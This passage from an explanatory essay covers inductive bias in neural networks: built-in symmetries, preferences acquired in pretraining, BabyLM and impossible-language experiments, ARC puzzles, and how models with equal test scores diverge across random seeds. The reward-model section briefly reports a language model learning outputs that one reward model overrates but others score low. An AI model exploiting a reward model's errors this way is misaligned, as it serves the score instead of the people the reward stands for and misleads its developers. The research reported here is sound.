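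Depending on the learner, this may give only a head start or also a faster rate of improvement. In the scaling law for data, the loss after D examples exceeds its floor by B/Dᵃ, so a head start means a lower B and a faster rate means a higher exponent a. For example, a learner might divide the range of each input into bins and store an average energy for each combination of bins. If its error is proportional to bin width, halving the error requires halving the width. With nine coordinates as inputs, this takes 2⁹ = 512 times as many bins and roughly 512 times as much data, but with three distances the factor is only 2³ = 8. Using distances therefore raises the exponent from 1/9 to 1/3, so the advantage grows with the dataset.

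A deep network may be able to learn the symmetry itself, which the bins cannot do. It would then need little extra data to handle different orientations, and building in the symmetry would save only the data needed to learn it. Wilson describes experiments that suggest this, using a method that biases a network toward a symmetry without enforcing it. On molecules, this soft bias worked as well as a hard constraint, and the network became almost perfectly equivariant after very little data. However, that network was already biased toward the symmetry, so the result does not show how quickly an ordinary network would learn it.

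Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, began with a built-in symmetry and later replaced it with data. Gruver and colleagues name proteins among the fields where built-in equivariance led to a breakthrough, and cite AlphaFold 2 (2021), whose final stage computes positions in a way that doesn't depend on the protein's orientation. AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced that stage with one that starts from random atom positions and gradually removes the noise. The new stage has no built-in rotation symmetry and is trained on randomly rotated structures instead. AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without the constraint. It doesn't show how much the constraint had helped, because the new version also changed much else and covers other molecules, such as DNA and drugs.

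### The price of a wrong bias and of a missing one

A symmetry that is exact in one setting can fail in another. Suppose a molecule is in an electric field. Its energy includes a term −pF cos θ, where p measures how unevenly its charge is distributed, F is the strength of the field and θ is the angle between the molecule and the field. A network that receives only the distances between atoms must give the same answer for every angle. If all orientations are equally likely, its best prediction for this term is zero, and its average squared error is p²F²/3 however much data it gets. To remove this error, the designer has to give the network the direction of the field as well.

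A model that lacks a useful bias, by contrast, needs more data. Suppose a constrained model has an error of 0.01 + 10/n after n examples, where the 0.01 is there because its constraint is slightly wrong, and a flexible model has an error of 1,000/n. With 10,000 examples the constrained model is far more accurate, with an error of 0.011 against 0.1. The two are equal at 99,000 examples, and with a million the flexible model's error is about a tenth of the constrained model's. If the constraint were exactly right, the 0.01 term would disappear and the constrained model would be more accurate at every dataset size, though the gap would shrink as the data grew.

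A soft bias can avoid most of both drawbacks. In the experiments Wilson describes, softly biased networks clearly beat constrained ones when the symmetry was only approximate or absent. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, argue that flexibility can even be the cautious choice. For example, an astronomer may be looking for the slight dimming of a star as a planet passes in front of it, while the telescope's sensitivity drifts. If the model of the drift is too rigid, some of the drift remains in the data and may look like a planet. A very flexible model avoids this error, although it could also absorb some of the planet's signal.

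Building a correct symmetry into a network can lower its score on test data that resembles the training data. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains a network to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. In one version, rescaling the distribution automatically rescales the samples. This version did better on distributions unlike those in training but somewhat worse on the training family, so a developer who tested only on that family would have chosen the version without this constraint. The paper suggests that the unconstrained version learned the typical scale of the training family, which helps on that family but hurts on others.

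### When data are scarce

Developers can enlarge some datasets by spending more on computation. Chemists, for instance, can calculate new training examples for a force field from quantum mechanics. But computation can't increase the number of patients available for a dataset on a rare disease.

A developer with spare computation but a fixed dataset can train on the same examples repeatedly. Smith and colleagues found that the best number of passes rose with the computing budget, and they trained their strongest network for eight passes over 4 billion images. However, repetition does not replace variety in the data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their transformers for 300 passes over the 1.3 million ImageNet images, the larger model still performed worse than the smaller one.

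Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as rotated or rescaled images, with the same labels. This puts human knowledge into the data instead of the architecture. That knowledge can also be wrong, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9 but keeps the label 6. Even correct augmentation does not guarantee that the network learns the symmetry. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) tested networks that outline objects in images where each object had been enlarged or shrunk separately. Training on such images made the networks more consistent, but not reliably so, even with a penalty for inconsistency in the loss.

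Developers can also use data from other tasks by starting with a pretrained network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained models on 19 varied tasks with only 1,000 examples each. The largest transformer averaged 77.6% accuracy and a large ResNet 76.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between the ResNet's runs. Even with so few examples per task, the built-in assumptions of convolution gave the ResNet no visible advantage, because both networks had already learned from 300 million other images.

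## Preferences that networks acquire from their training data

Pretraining on a large dataset also affects how a network learns its next task. It changes the starting weights, and these can determine which function the network learns when several fit the new dataset. Pretraining can therefore improve on a network's initial inductive bias without changing its hypothesis space, since a pretrained network can compute exactly the same functions as an untrained one of the same design.

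A model with two weights shows the effect. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that in the new dataset both features always equal the label, which is 1 or −1. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. Because the two features are always equal, the loss gradients ∂L/∂w₁ and ∂L/∂w₂ are also equal, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. From (0, 0) it ends at (0.5, 0.5). If an earlier task left the weights at (0.8, 0), it ends at (0.9, 0.1). On the input (1, −1), where the features disagree, the model that started at (0, 0) outputs 0 and the pretrained one outputs 0.8, close to the 1 it would output if it used only the first feature.

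This acquired preference is a soft bias, which a single additional example can override. If the dataset also includes the input (1, −1) with the label −1, only the weights (0, 1) fit every example, and gradient descent finds them from either starting point.

### Surface cues or grammar

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether pretraining on text teaches a real language model to prefer grammatical rules to superficial ones. They used RoBERTa, which learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them. They fine-tuned the pretrained model to sort sentences into two classes, using examples whose labels fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one.

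Suppose class 1 contains sentences like "The cats who eat mice are purring" and class 0 contains sentences like "Cats who are eating mice purr". The rule separating them could be that the main verb ends in "-ing", or that the sentence contains the word "the". The test uses sentences where these two rules disagree, such as "Cats who eat mice are purring".

The team paired four grammatical features with five surface features, such as sentence length and capital letters, to make 20 tasks of this kind. They pretrained three models on each of four amounts of text, from a million to a billion words, and also tested the public version of RoBERTa, which had trained on about 30 billion. The score for each task ran from −1, if a model always followed the surface rule, to 1, if it always followed the grammatical one.

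A model might follow the surface rule because it cannot recognise the grammatical feature. To rule this out, the team also fine-tuned every model on each feature alone. Most models learned most features almost perfectly, even after little pretraining. The exceptions were two grammatical features that models pretrained on less than 100 million words learned poorly. The team dropped the cases where a model had failed.

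In another set of experiments, they replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that only the grammatical rule fits.

| Words of pretraining text | Usual rule with no such sentences | Number at which grammar overtakes the surface cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | Not fully, even with 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Surface | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 10 and 30 |
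| About 30 billion | Often grammar | Already happening with none |

Models learned to recognise grammatical features long before they learned to prefer them. Pretraining also reduced the number of examples they needed later. A model pretrained on a billion words of general text needed only a few dozen informative sentences to abandon a rule based on surface features.

The models differed in more than the amount of training text. The team chose the model size separately for each amount, and the public RoBERTa was also trained on news and web pages, while the others had only Wikipedia and self-published books. The preferences also varied by feature. Most models ignored sentence length from the start but strongly favoured capital letters over grammar.

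Warstadt and colleagues consider a preference for grammar helpful, and for most language tasks it is. But it would hinder a developer who wants a network to pick out headlines by their capital letters. A network keeps the preferences it learned from earlier data, including social associations, and these may not suit the next task.

### How many words a child hears

Thirty billion words is far more than anyone hears in a lifetime. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) estimates that a 13-year-old may have heard about 100 million words, while Meta's Llama 3 models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. These figures differ by a factor of 150,000, or about five orders of magnitude, though the paper describes the gap as three to four. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate of 2 to 7 million words heard per year. At 7 million a year,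 a person would need more than a million years to hear as many words as Llama 3 trained on, even allowing for tokens that are only parts of words.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well language models learn from an amount of text closer to what a human encounters. One track allows 10 million words and another 100 million. Entrants usually measure grammar with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

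Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, compared models from the first three rounds and related studies. The best scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million, so ten times as much text added only five percentage points. The models also tended to stay weak on the constructions they had failed to learn from 10 million words. Individual people agree with the expected answers a little under 90% of the time, and their majority vote does so 96% of the time.

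The average also hides some serious failures. A version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on constructions that linguists consider especially hard to learn from what children hear. It did barely better than chance at turning statements into questions, and training on more text did not help.

Recent rounds of the BabyLM Challenge have brought little improvement in models trained on 100 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning entry averaged 58.4 on language tasks, below the 63.0 that the organisers got from the previous year's winning design. With 10 million words, the winner scored 58.3, slightly above that design's 57.3.

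*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a track with Dutch and Chinese for the fourth round of BabyLM. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), a model that learns how to divide words into pieces scored 78.2% on BLiMP with 100 million words of English, compared with 74.7% for the GPT-2 baseline. But the new model scored only 22.3% on a test of tracking objects as they move between boxes, where guessing gives 20%.

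### Why the comparison with children is disputed

The simplest objection is that a child does not start from random weights. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that billions of years of evolution have shaped the way people learn. If evolution served partly as pretraining, then 100 million words is only part of the human training data, and a child could equally be compared with a pretrained network learning a new language.

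Noam Chomsky has long argued for a version of this view that is specific to language. The sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one, so he concludes that they must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. These constraints would be a hard bias in the terms used here. If a network without them learned grammar as well as children do from the same amount of text, that would show that the constraints are unnecessary.

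Bazin and colleagues conclude that no BabyLM has done this, and that researchers who cite the competition to refute Chomsky are therefore mistaken. They add that the failures do not prove him right either, because a different network or training method might still succeed.

Children also see and touch what people talk about, but so far, adding pictures has not made language models learn faster. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in the image and text track beat the organisers' baselines. The only entry in 2025 did not beat them either. This is only weak evidence that the senses do not matter, because entrants had to use image data that another program had already processed, and Charpentier and colleagues accept that this may have held the models back.

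Another difference is that children learn through conversation. The 2025 round let a small model write text and receive feedback from a larger one. The best entry in that track used a Llama model to score its stories. It averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, barely above the track's baseline of 54.1 and well below the best text-only models. Even a better result would have been hard to compare with children's learning, because the Llama model had been trained on trillions of words.

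The training also gives models an advantage over children, since a model may read its 100 million words ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of an earlier round defended repetition by arguing that people can keep learning from their memories, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for that assumption.

The kind of text matters less than one might expect. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia, although another study found an advantage for child-oriented text. Bazin and colleagues take the lack of a consistent effect as a sign that these networks and children learn differently. That seems plausible, but BLiMP may be too coarse to show what conversations with children contribute.

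### Languages that no one speaks

Chomsky also objects that language models learn too much. In a 2023 essay, he and two coauthors claimed that such models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", which would mean that they learn English no more easily than languages no human could acquire. If so, we could learn nothing from their success with English about why human languages are the way they are.

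Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission*. They made artificial languages by altering English text with fixed procedures, then trained small GPT-2 models on each language from random weights. In some languages, they shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or in a fixed order that depended on the sentence's length. In others, they reversed all or part of the sentence. In a third group, they placed a marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb instead of directly after it. Linguists often regard rules that count words as impossible in human languages.

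The team measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. English and the versions closest to it reached low perplexities faster than the altered languages. The random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles. The models also learned the verb markers less well when they had to count words to place them.

Some of these results reflect the languages more than the learner. "The dog barked" has three words and so six possible orders. A shuffle that makes all six equally likely adds ln 6, or about 1.8 nats, to the loss of even a perfect predictor, so the poor results on random shuffles are no evidence of a bias. But a fixed, reversible rearrangement gives each new sentence exactly the same probability as the English one it came from. A perfect predictor would have the same total loss on both languages, so the extra loss on fixed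 shuffles comes from how GPT-2 learns.

Critics accept this but doubt that it is a human bias. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that models learn many impossible languages as well as real ones, and that the difficult ones are just more complex or random. The fixed shuffles fit this description, since they need a separate arbitrary order for every sentence length. A general preference for simple rules would make them harder to learn, even without any special sensitivity to human language.

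Tests on other languages partly support the critics. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that GPT-2 usually learned a real language better than altered versions of it, but that its performance did not fully separate the real languages from the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that the models often learned the impossible version better. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), by contrast, the loss of small GPT-2 models was about twice as high on reversed sentences as on natural ones. This result is hard to reconcile with the other experiments, where full reversal made almost no difference. The runs were also short, with fewer than 200 recorded steps.

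#### Larger models

In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with much larger models. This table shows how much higher, in percent, perplexity was on each altered language than on the corresponding version of English.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
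| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on word order and more on meaning, so they can learn any language that preserves the meaning. But the Llama and Qwen models had already trained on 9 and 18 trillion tokens, respectively, before they saw an altered sentence. They may have learned the impossible languages easily because they already knew English and only had to work out the change. The Qwen results support this explanation, because the gap for fixed shuffles did not shrink between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters when the amount of pretraining stayed the same. Since the experiment tested what pretrained models can learn next, it provides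 little evidence about the bias of an untrained one.

#### What people do

The comparison also needs evidence about people, which is scarce. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) notes that raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical, and adults in experiments already speak another language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by two of the researchers behind the GPT-2 experiments, cites a 2003 study in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. People, like networks, may therefore be able to learn such rules without favouring them.

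The reply argues that the biases that help with language may be soft and useful for many other tasks. Its main candidate is information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) notes that the languages hardest for models are mostly those that break up these local patterns. It also describes a study in which models eventually did almost as well on altered languages as on real ones but took longer to learn the altered ones.

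A preference for local patterns would account for most of these results. Fixed shuffles scatter related words and are hard to learn, whereas a full reversal keeps neighbouring words together and is easy to learn. Such a preference would favour most human languages without excluding other languages. Chomsky's critics are therefore right that networks favour some languages over others, though he is also right that networks have no firm boundary between possible and impossible languages.

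### Distilling a chosen prior into a network

Text collected from the internet gives a network whatever preferences it happens to contain. A researcher can also choose the preference first and then generate data that teach it. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this with a prior, a probability distribution over possible languages that says which ones a learner should expect before seeing any data. The method works as follows:

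1. Write down the prior. Theirs covered simple formal languages, which are sets of symbol strings that follow a rule, such as any number of repetitions of "AB".
2. Draw a language from the prior and generate some strings from it.
3. Train a copy of the network briefly on a few of these strings, and measure its loss on others from the same language.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that the same brief training would have given a lower loss.
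5. Repeat with thousands of languages.

In the two-weight model above, this means deliberately searching for starting weights such as (0.8, 0), which again produces a soft bias.

After this preparation, the network could learn new formal languages from a few examples, roughly as well as a program that applied Bayes' rule to an explicit prior. Such programs are usually too slow for large amounts of ordinary text, but the network could also learn from a corpus of English, where it did slightly better than a network that had started from random weights.

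The small gain on English is unsurprising because a prior over short symbol patterns contains little of what makes English predictable. The network also didn't need less data overall, because it was first trained on a huge number of artificial strings. The method is useful because a computer can generate those strings easily, and a researcher can change the prior to test what a particular preference contributes.

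*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) added a training stage before the natural text, meant to give networks a preference for the structures of human language, and then tested the networks on impossible languages. In one comparison, natural language was easier for all the networks, whichever early training they had received. A preference for natural language is therefore evidence that the extra stage worked only if it is stronger than the preference in control networks trained without that stage.

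### Puzzles with a handful of examples

Language models also acquire from their training data the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Charpentier and colleagues hoped to test the BabyLM entries by prompting alone, but found that 100 million words were not enough for robust learning from a prompt. They cite earlier research in which the components needed for such learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

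The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of puzzles that test learning from a few examples. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red, for example. With ten colours, even a three-by-three grid has a billion possible answers, so a solver that finds the right one from three examples must have a strong and suitable bias.

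OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for its GPT-6 Astra model. The number of examples per puzzle had not changed, so the newer model learns far more from each example. It does not necessarily need less data in total, because it may have trained on many similar puzzles. It may also use much more computation on each attempt. The scores measure how efficiently a model learns after pretraining and do not account for the data and computation used in pretraining.

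The total is easier to count for small models trained only on such puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer. Its training data included no ordinary text, and it solved about 45% of the puzzles in the original ARC-AGI and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2. The 8% is higher than o3's score, but the two models were tested on different sets of puzzles.

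This network trained on roughly a thousand puzzles, augmented by rotating the grids and swapping the colours. It also trained on the example pairs of the test puzzles, though not on their answers, so it could not attempt a new puzzle without further training.

The network in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It has 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights for each puzzle, and trains by searching for the shortest description of the grids. It solved about 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the original version of ARC-AGI. A single puzzle has too little data to give the network a preference among possible answers, so the preference comes from the rule that shorter descriptions are better and from symmetries that Liao and Gu built into the architecture by hand.

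## Models with equal test scores that behave differently

Starting weights can also differ by chance. In the two-weight example, where both features always equal the label, gradient descent leaves the difference w₁ − w₂ unchanged. A model that starts at (0.3, −0.2) ends at (0.75, 0.25), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.3) ends at (0.25, 0.75). Neither makes errors on new examples from the same source. On the input (1, −1), however, the output is w₁ − w₂, which depends entirely on the random starting weights, so the first model outputs 0.5 and the second −0.5.

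D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many functions with about equally low expected loss on new examples from the same source as the training data. This is a problem when those functions behave differently on other inputs. An ordinary test set estimates only this expected loss, so the functions get similar test scores despite their differences.

Teney and colleagues, who introduced the term "underspecification gap", also define the degree of underspecification as the share of the hypothesis space made up of models that have a low loss on training and validation data, but any two of which disagree on nearly every out-of-distribution input. With two labels, at least two of any three models must agree on each input, so the definition, taken literally, allows no more than two such models. In practice, researchers measure underspecification by retraining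 models.

### The retraining protocol

D'Amour and colleagues train the same pipeline several times and change only something that should not matter. This is usually the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights, the order of the examples and other random choices. They check that the models score nearly equally on the ordinary test set, then run them on stress tests, which check for behaviour that the application needs but the ordinary test set does not measure. A stress test may compare accuracy between groups of people, use inputs from a different source, or alter one detail of an input and record how the output changes.

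A spread in stress test results is good evidence of underspecification if it is large, ordinary test scores do not predict it, and it exceeds the noise expected from a small test set. The protocol tends to underestimate the problem because developers also make many other arbitrary choices, such as the learning rate, that could produce more models with the same test score.

Linear models have this problem too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 of them to predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of them to represent the group. Models that used different representatives were about equally accurate for a mostly British population, but their accuracy varied far more for people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two populations was only 0.135, so the best models for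 the first were often not the best for the second.

### Fifty copies of an image classifier

For image recognition, the team trained 50 copies of the convolutional network ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network of the same type, pretrained on the 300 million images of JFT-300M. The stress tests used ImageNet photographs with strong artificial distortions and ObjectNet's photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

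| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test set. A developer could not have used the ordinary test scores to predict which models would do best under a given distortion, because the correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero.

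The BiT models were more accurate than the ResNet-50 models on every test. Their accuracy varied less from model to model on pixelated images, but more on altered contrast and ObjectNet. All 30 BiT models started from the same pretrained network, so the table leaves out any variation that pretraining would add. BiT is also a larger model trained on more data, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement in average accuracy came from the data.

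Pairs of BiT models also disagreed with each other less often than pairs of ResNet-50 models. On ordinary test images from the classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, two BiT models gave different labels 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.5% for two ResNet-50 models. On ObjectNet, these figures rose to 25.3% and 50.9%.

### Cameras, skin types and occupations

D'Amour and colleagues then studied a network that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. They fine-tuned ten copies on photographs from several types of camera and tested them on a type that was absent from training. The copies' results varied more on the new camera type. Its test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary one, but a statistical test suggested that its smaller size did not explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

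Two of the copies also differed clearly in calibration on the new camera, though their calibration was nearly identical on the familiar ones. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual frequencies, so that about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the disease. A clinic that refers patients above a fixed predicted risk would therefore refer different numbers of patients depending on which copy it installed.

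The evidence on skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of a network that classifies photographs of skin differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. Sampling noise could easily explain the variation for three of the four skin types tested. It was a less likely explanation for the second darkest type (p = 0.03), but with four independent tests, the chance of at least one result this extreme from noise alone is about 11%. The team describes the finding as exploratory.

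The study of gender used BERT, the Google language model on which RoBERTa is based. The team pretrained five copies with different seeds and fine-tuned each of them 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. For each of a list of occupations, they then compared two scores, such as

similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking").

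A model that ignores gender gives a difference of about zero for every occupation. Across the 100 models, the correlation between the differences and the actual percentage of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Yet all the models did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with occupational statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

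Strong gender associations are therefore not necessary for high accuracy on these tasks. The pretraining seed also affected these associations, especially for pronouns, where models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to have similar correlations. A company that fine-tunes one downloaded pretrained model many times will see only part of the variation.

### A hundred models and one rule of grammar

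In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test examples, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

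The stress test included pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. A model that answers yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first gets all of these pairs wrong. Accuracy on them ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%, so even the best model had not learned the grammar reliably. The training data encourage the word-matching shortcut in all the models, but how much each model relies on it depends on chance.

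McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that are equally attractive to a learner with a weak inductive bias, and that reducing the variation may require a stronger bias. Later work supports the first part of this explanation. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that use grammar and those that match words lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their five pretrained copies of BERT and found that the pretraining seed also affected the results.

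Differences in test scores between seeds can be noise from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning a small and a large BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The small models' test errors had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points. The estimated figure for an unlimited test set was 0.21 points, so most of the apparent variation was noise, and choosing the 15% of seeds with the best validation scores improved test accuracy by only 0.09 points. For the large models, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of the variation was real.

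### Reward models

To make a chatbot more helpful, developers often train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared. The reward model scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, or they generate several answers with it and return the one with the highest score. Either way, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on.

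In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per size for every task. On ordinary test pairs, these were almost equally accurate. The largest ones agreed with people's choices between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds were used to select the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. This held for summaries and for chatbot answers, at all three sizes.

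Training a language model against one of the reward models made the disagreement worse. The language model learned to write outputs that that reward model scored highly but the others scored much lower. Here training itself causes a distribution shift, moving the outputs towards the errors of whichever reward model the developers used.

### Newer models and larger datasets

Language models that differ only in their random seed often score about the same on average. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Benchmark accuracy was mostly consistent within each size, and only two runs were outliers.

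Individual answers were less consistent. The team measured agreement with Cohen's κ,

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be for random guesses among four options, this means that two models gave the same answer about 62.5% of the time.

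*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found more stability in tests of grammar. It compared three seeds on each of 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and configuration, scoring learning from 0 to 1. The median gap between the best and worst seeds was 0.02, but the gap was at least 0.16 in about a tenth of the combinations.

The amount of relevant data may explain part of this pattern. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked how much the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds differed during training. The probabilities first became more alike and then less alike. They slowly converged again in larger models, but never did in smaller ones. Predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words, such as "the", than for rare tokens and content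 words. Even a dataset with billions of words can contain very few examples of a rare word.

A speech recognition experiment shows much larger differences. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter speech model six times on 460 hours of clear recordings. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words per 100 words spoken. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six models differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the best model on the first test was the worst on the second. Three copies of a model four times as large differed by up to 0.06 points on the first test and 2.66 points on the second.

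Every run began from the same weights, so random initialization could not have caused these differences. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, removed only a small part of the variation. The order of the training examples is the most likely remaining cause, though the team did not rule out small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations.

The seed also affected the gaps in error rate between groups. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual uncertainty interval for a single model, which accounts only for the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. The team compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio. In one set of nine runs, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic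 groups, and compression accounted for 8.3%. But compression mattered far more than the seed for the gaps between genders and between age groups.

Increasing the training data from 460 to 960 hours of recordings reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it. The seed caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours, but in only 6 with 960 hours, which included more varied recordings. Quantity alone does not explain the change, because the variation between seeds increased when the team went from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings. It also increased when the team trained three times on the same 460 hours. Variety may matter more than quantity, but the experiment was too small to separate their effects.

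A larger dataset can therefore improve average robustness without determining how any one model will behave. These language and speech models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and pretraining a leading system several times to measure the variation would be extremely expensive.

### Different decisions for the same person

Models with equal test scores can also disagree about ordinary cases, without any distribution shift. This is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank has two models that each make the right decision for 90% of applicants. Whenever they disagree on a yes/no decision, exactly one of them is wrong, so they can disagree about at most 10% + 10% = 20% of applicants. If both were right 98% of the time, the limit would be 4%. Consistent with this, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that, on medical tasks, models with more capacity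 gave fewer conflicting predictions because they were more accurate. But where the inputs don't determine the outcome, no model can always be right, so the limit can't fall to zero.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that fine-tuned language models also vary substantially across random seeds in their predictions on individual test examples. It proposes measuring the consistency of these predictions alongside accuracy.

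*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* calls such outcomes arbitrary and potentially harmful. A bank can cite an applicant's debts to justify refusing a loan, but if an equally accurate model would have accepted the same person, the debts do not fully explain the refusal. The refusal also depended on the choice of random seed, which has nothing to do with the applicant.

The defence that borderline decisions are always partly arbitrary is reasonable for a single loan decision, but much weaker for a model that a bank uses for years. Two loan officers may also disagree about an applicant, and a lottery can be a fair way to choose between people with equally good claims. But a lottery would give a rejected applicant a new chance each time, while the model gives the same answer if they reapply with the same details. If several banks buy the same model, the applicant may be refused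 everywhere.

The bank also has a better option, which weakens the defence. It can train several models, find the applicants they disagree about, and ask those applicants for more information or pass their cases to a person. Disagreement is concentrated among some applicants, so many others would get the same decision from every model. If the bank knows which cases are in doubt and still decides them by random seed, it can't easily claim that doing so is unavoidable.

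### Stress tests and their cost

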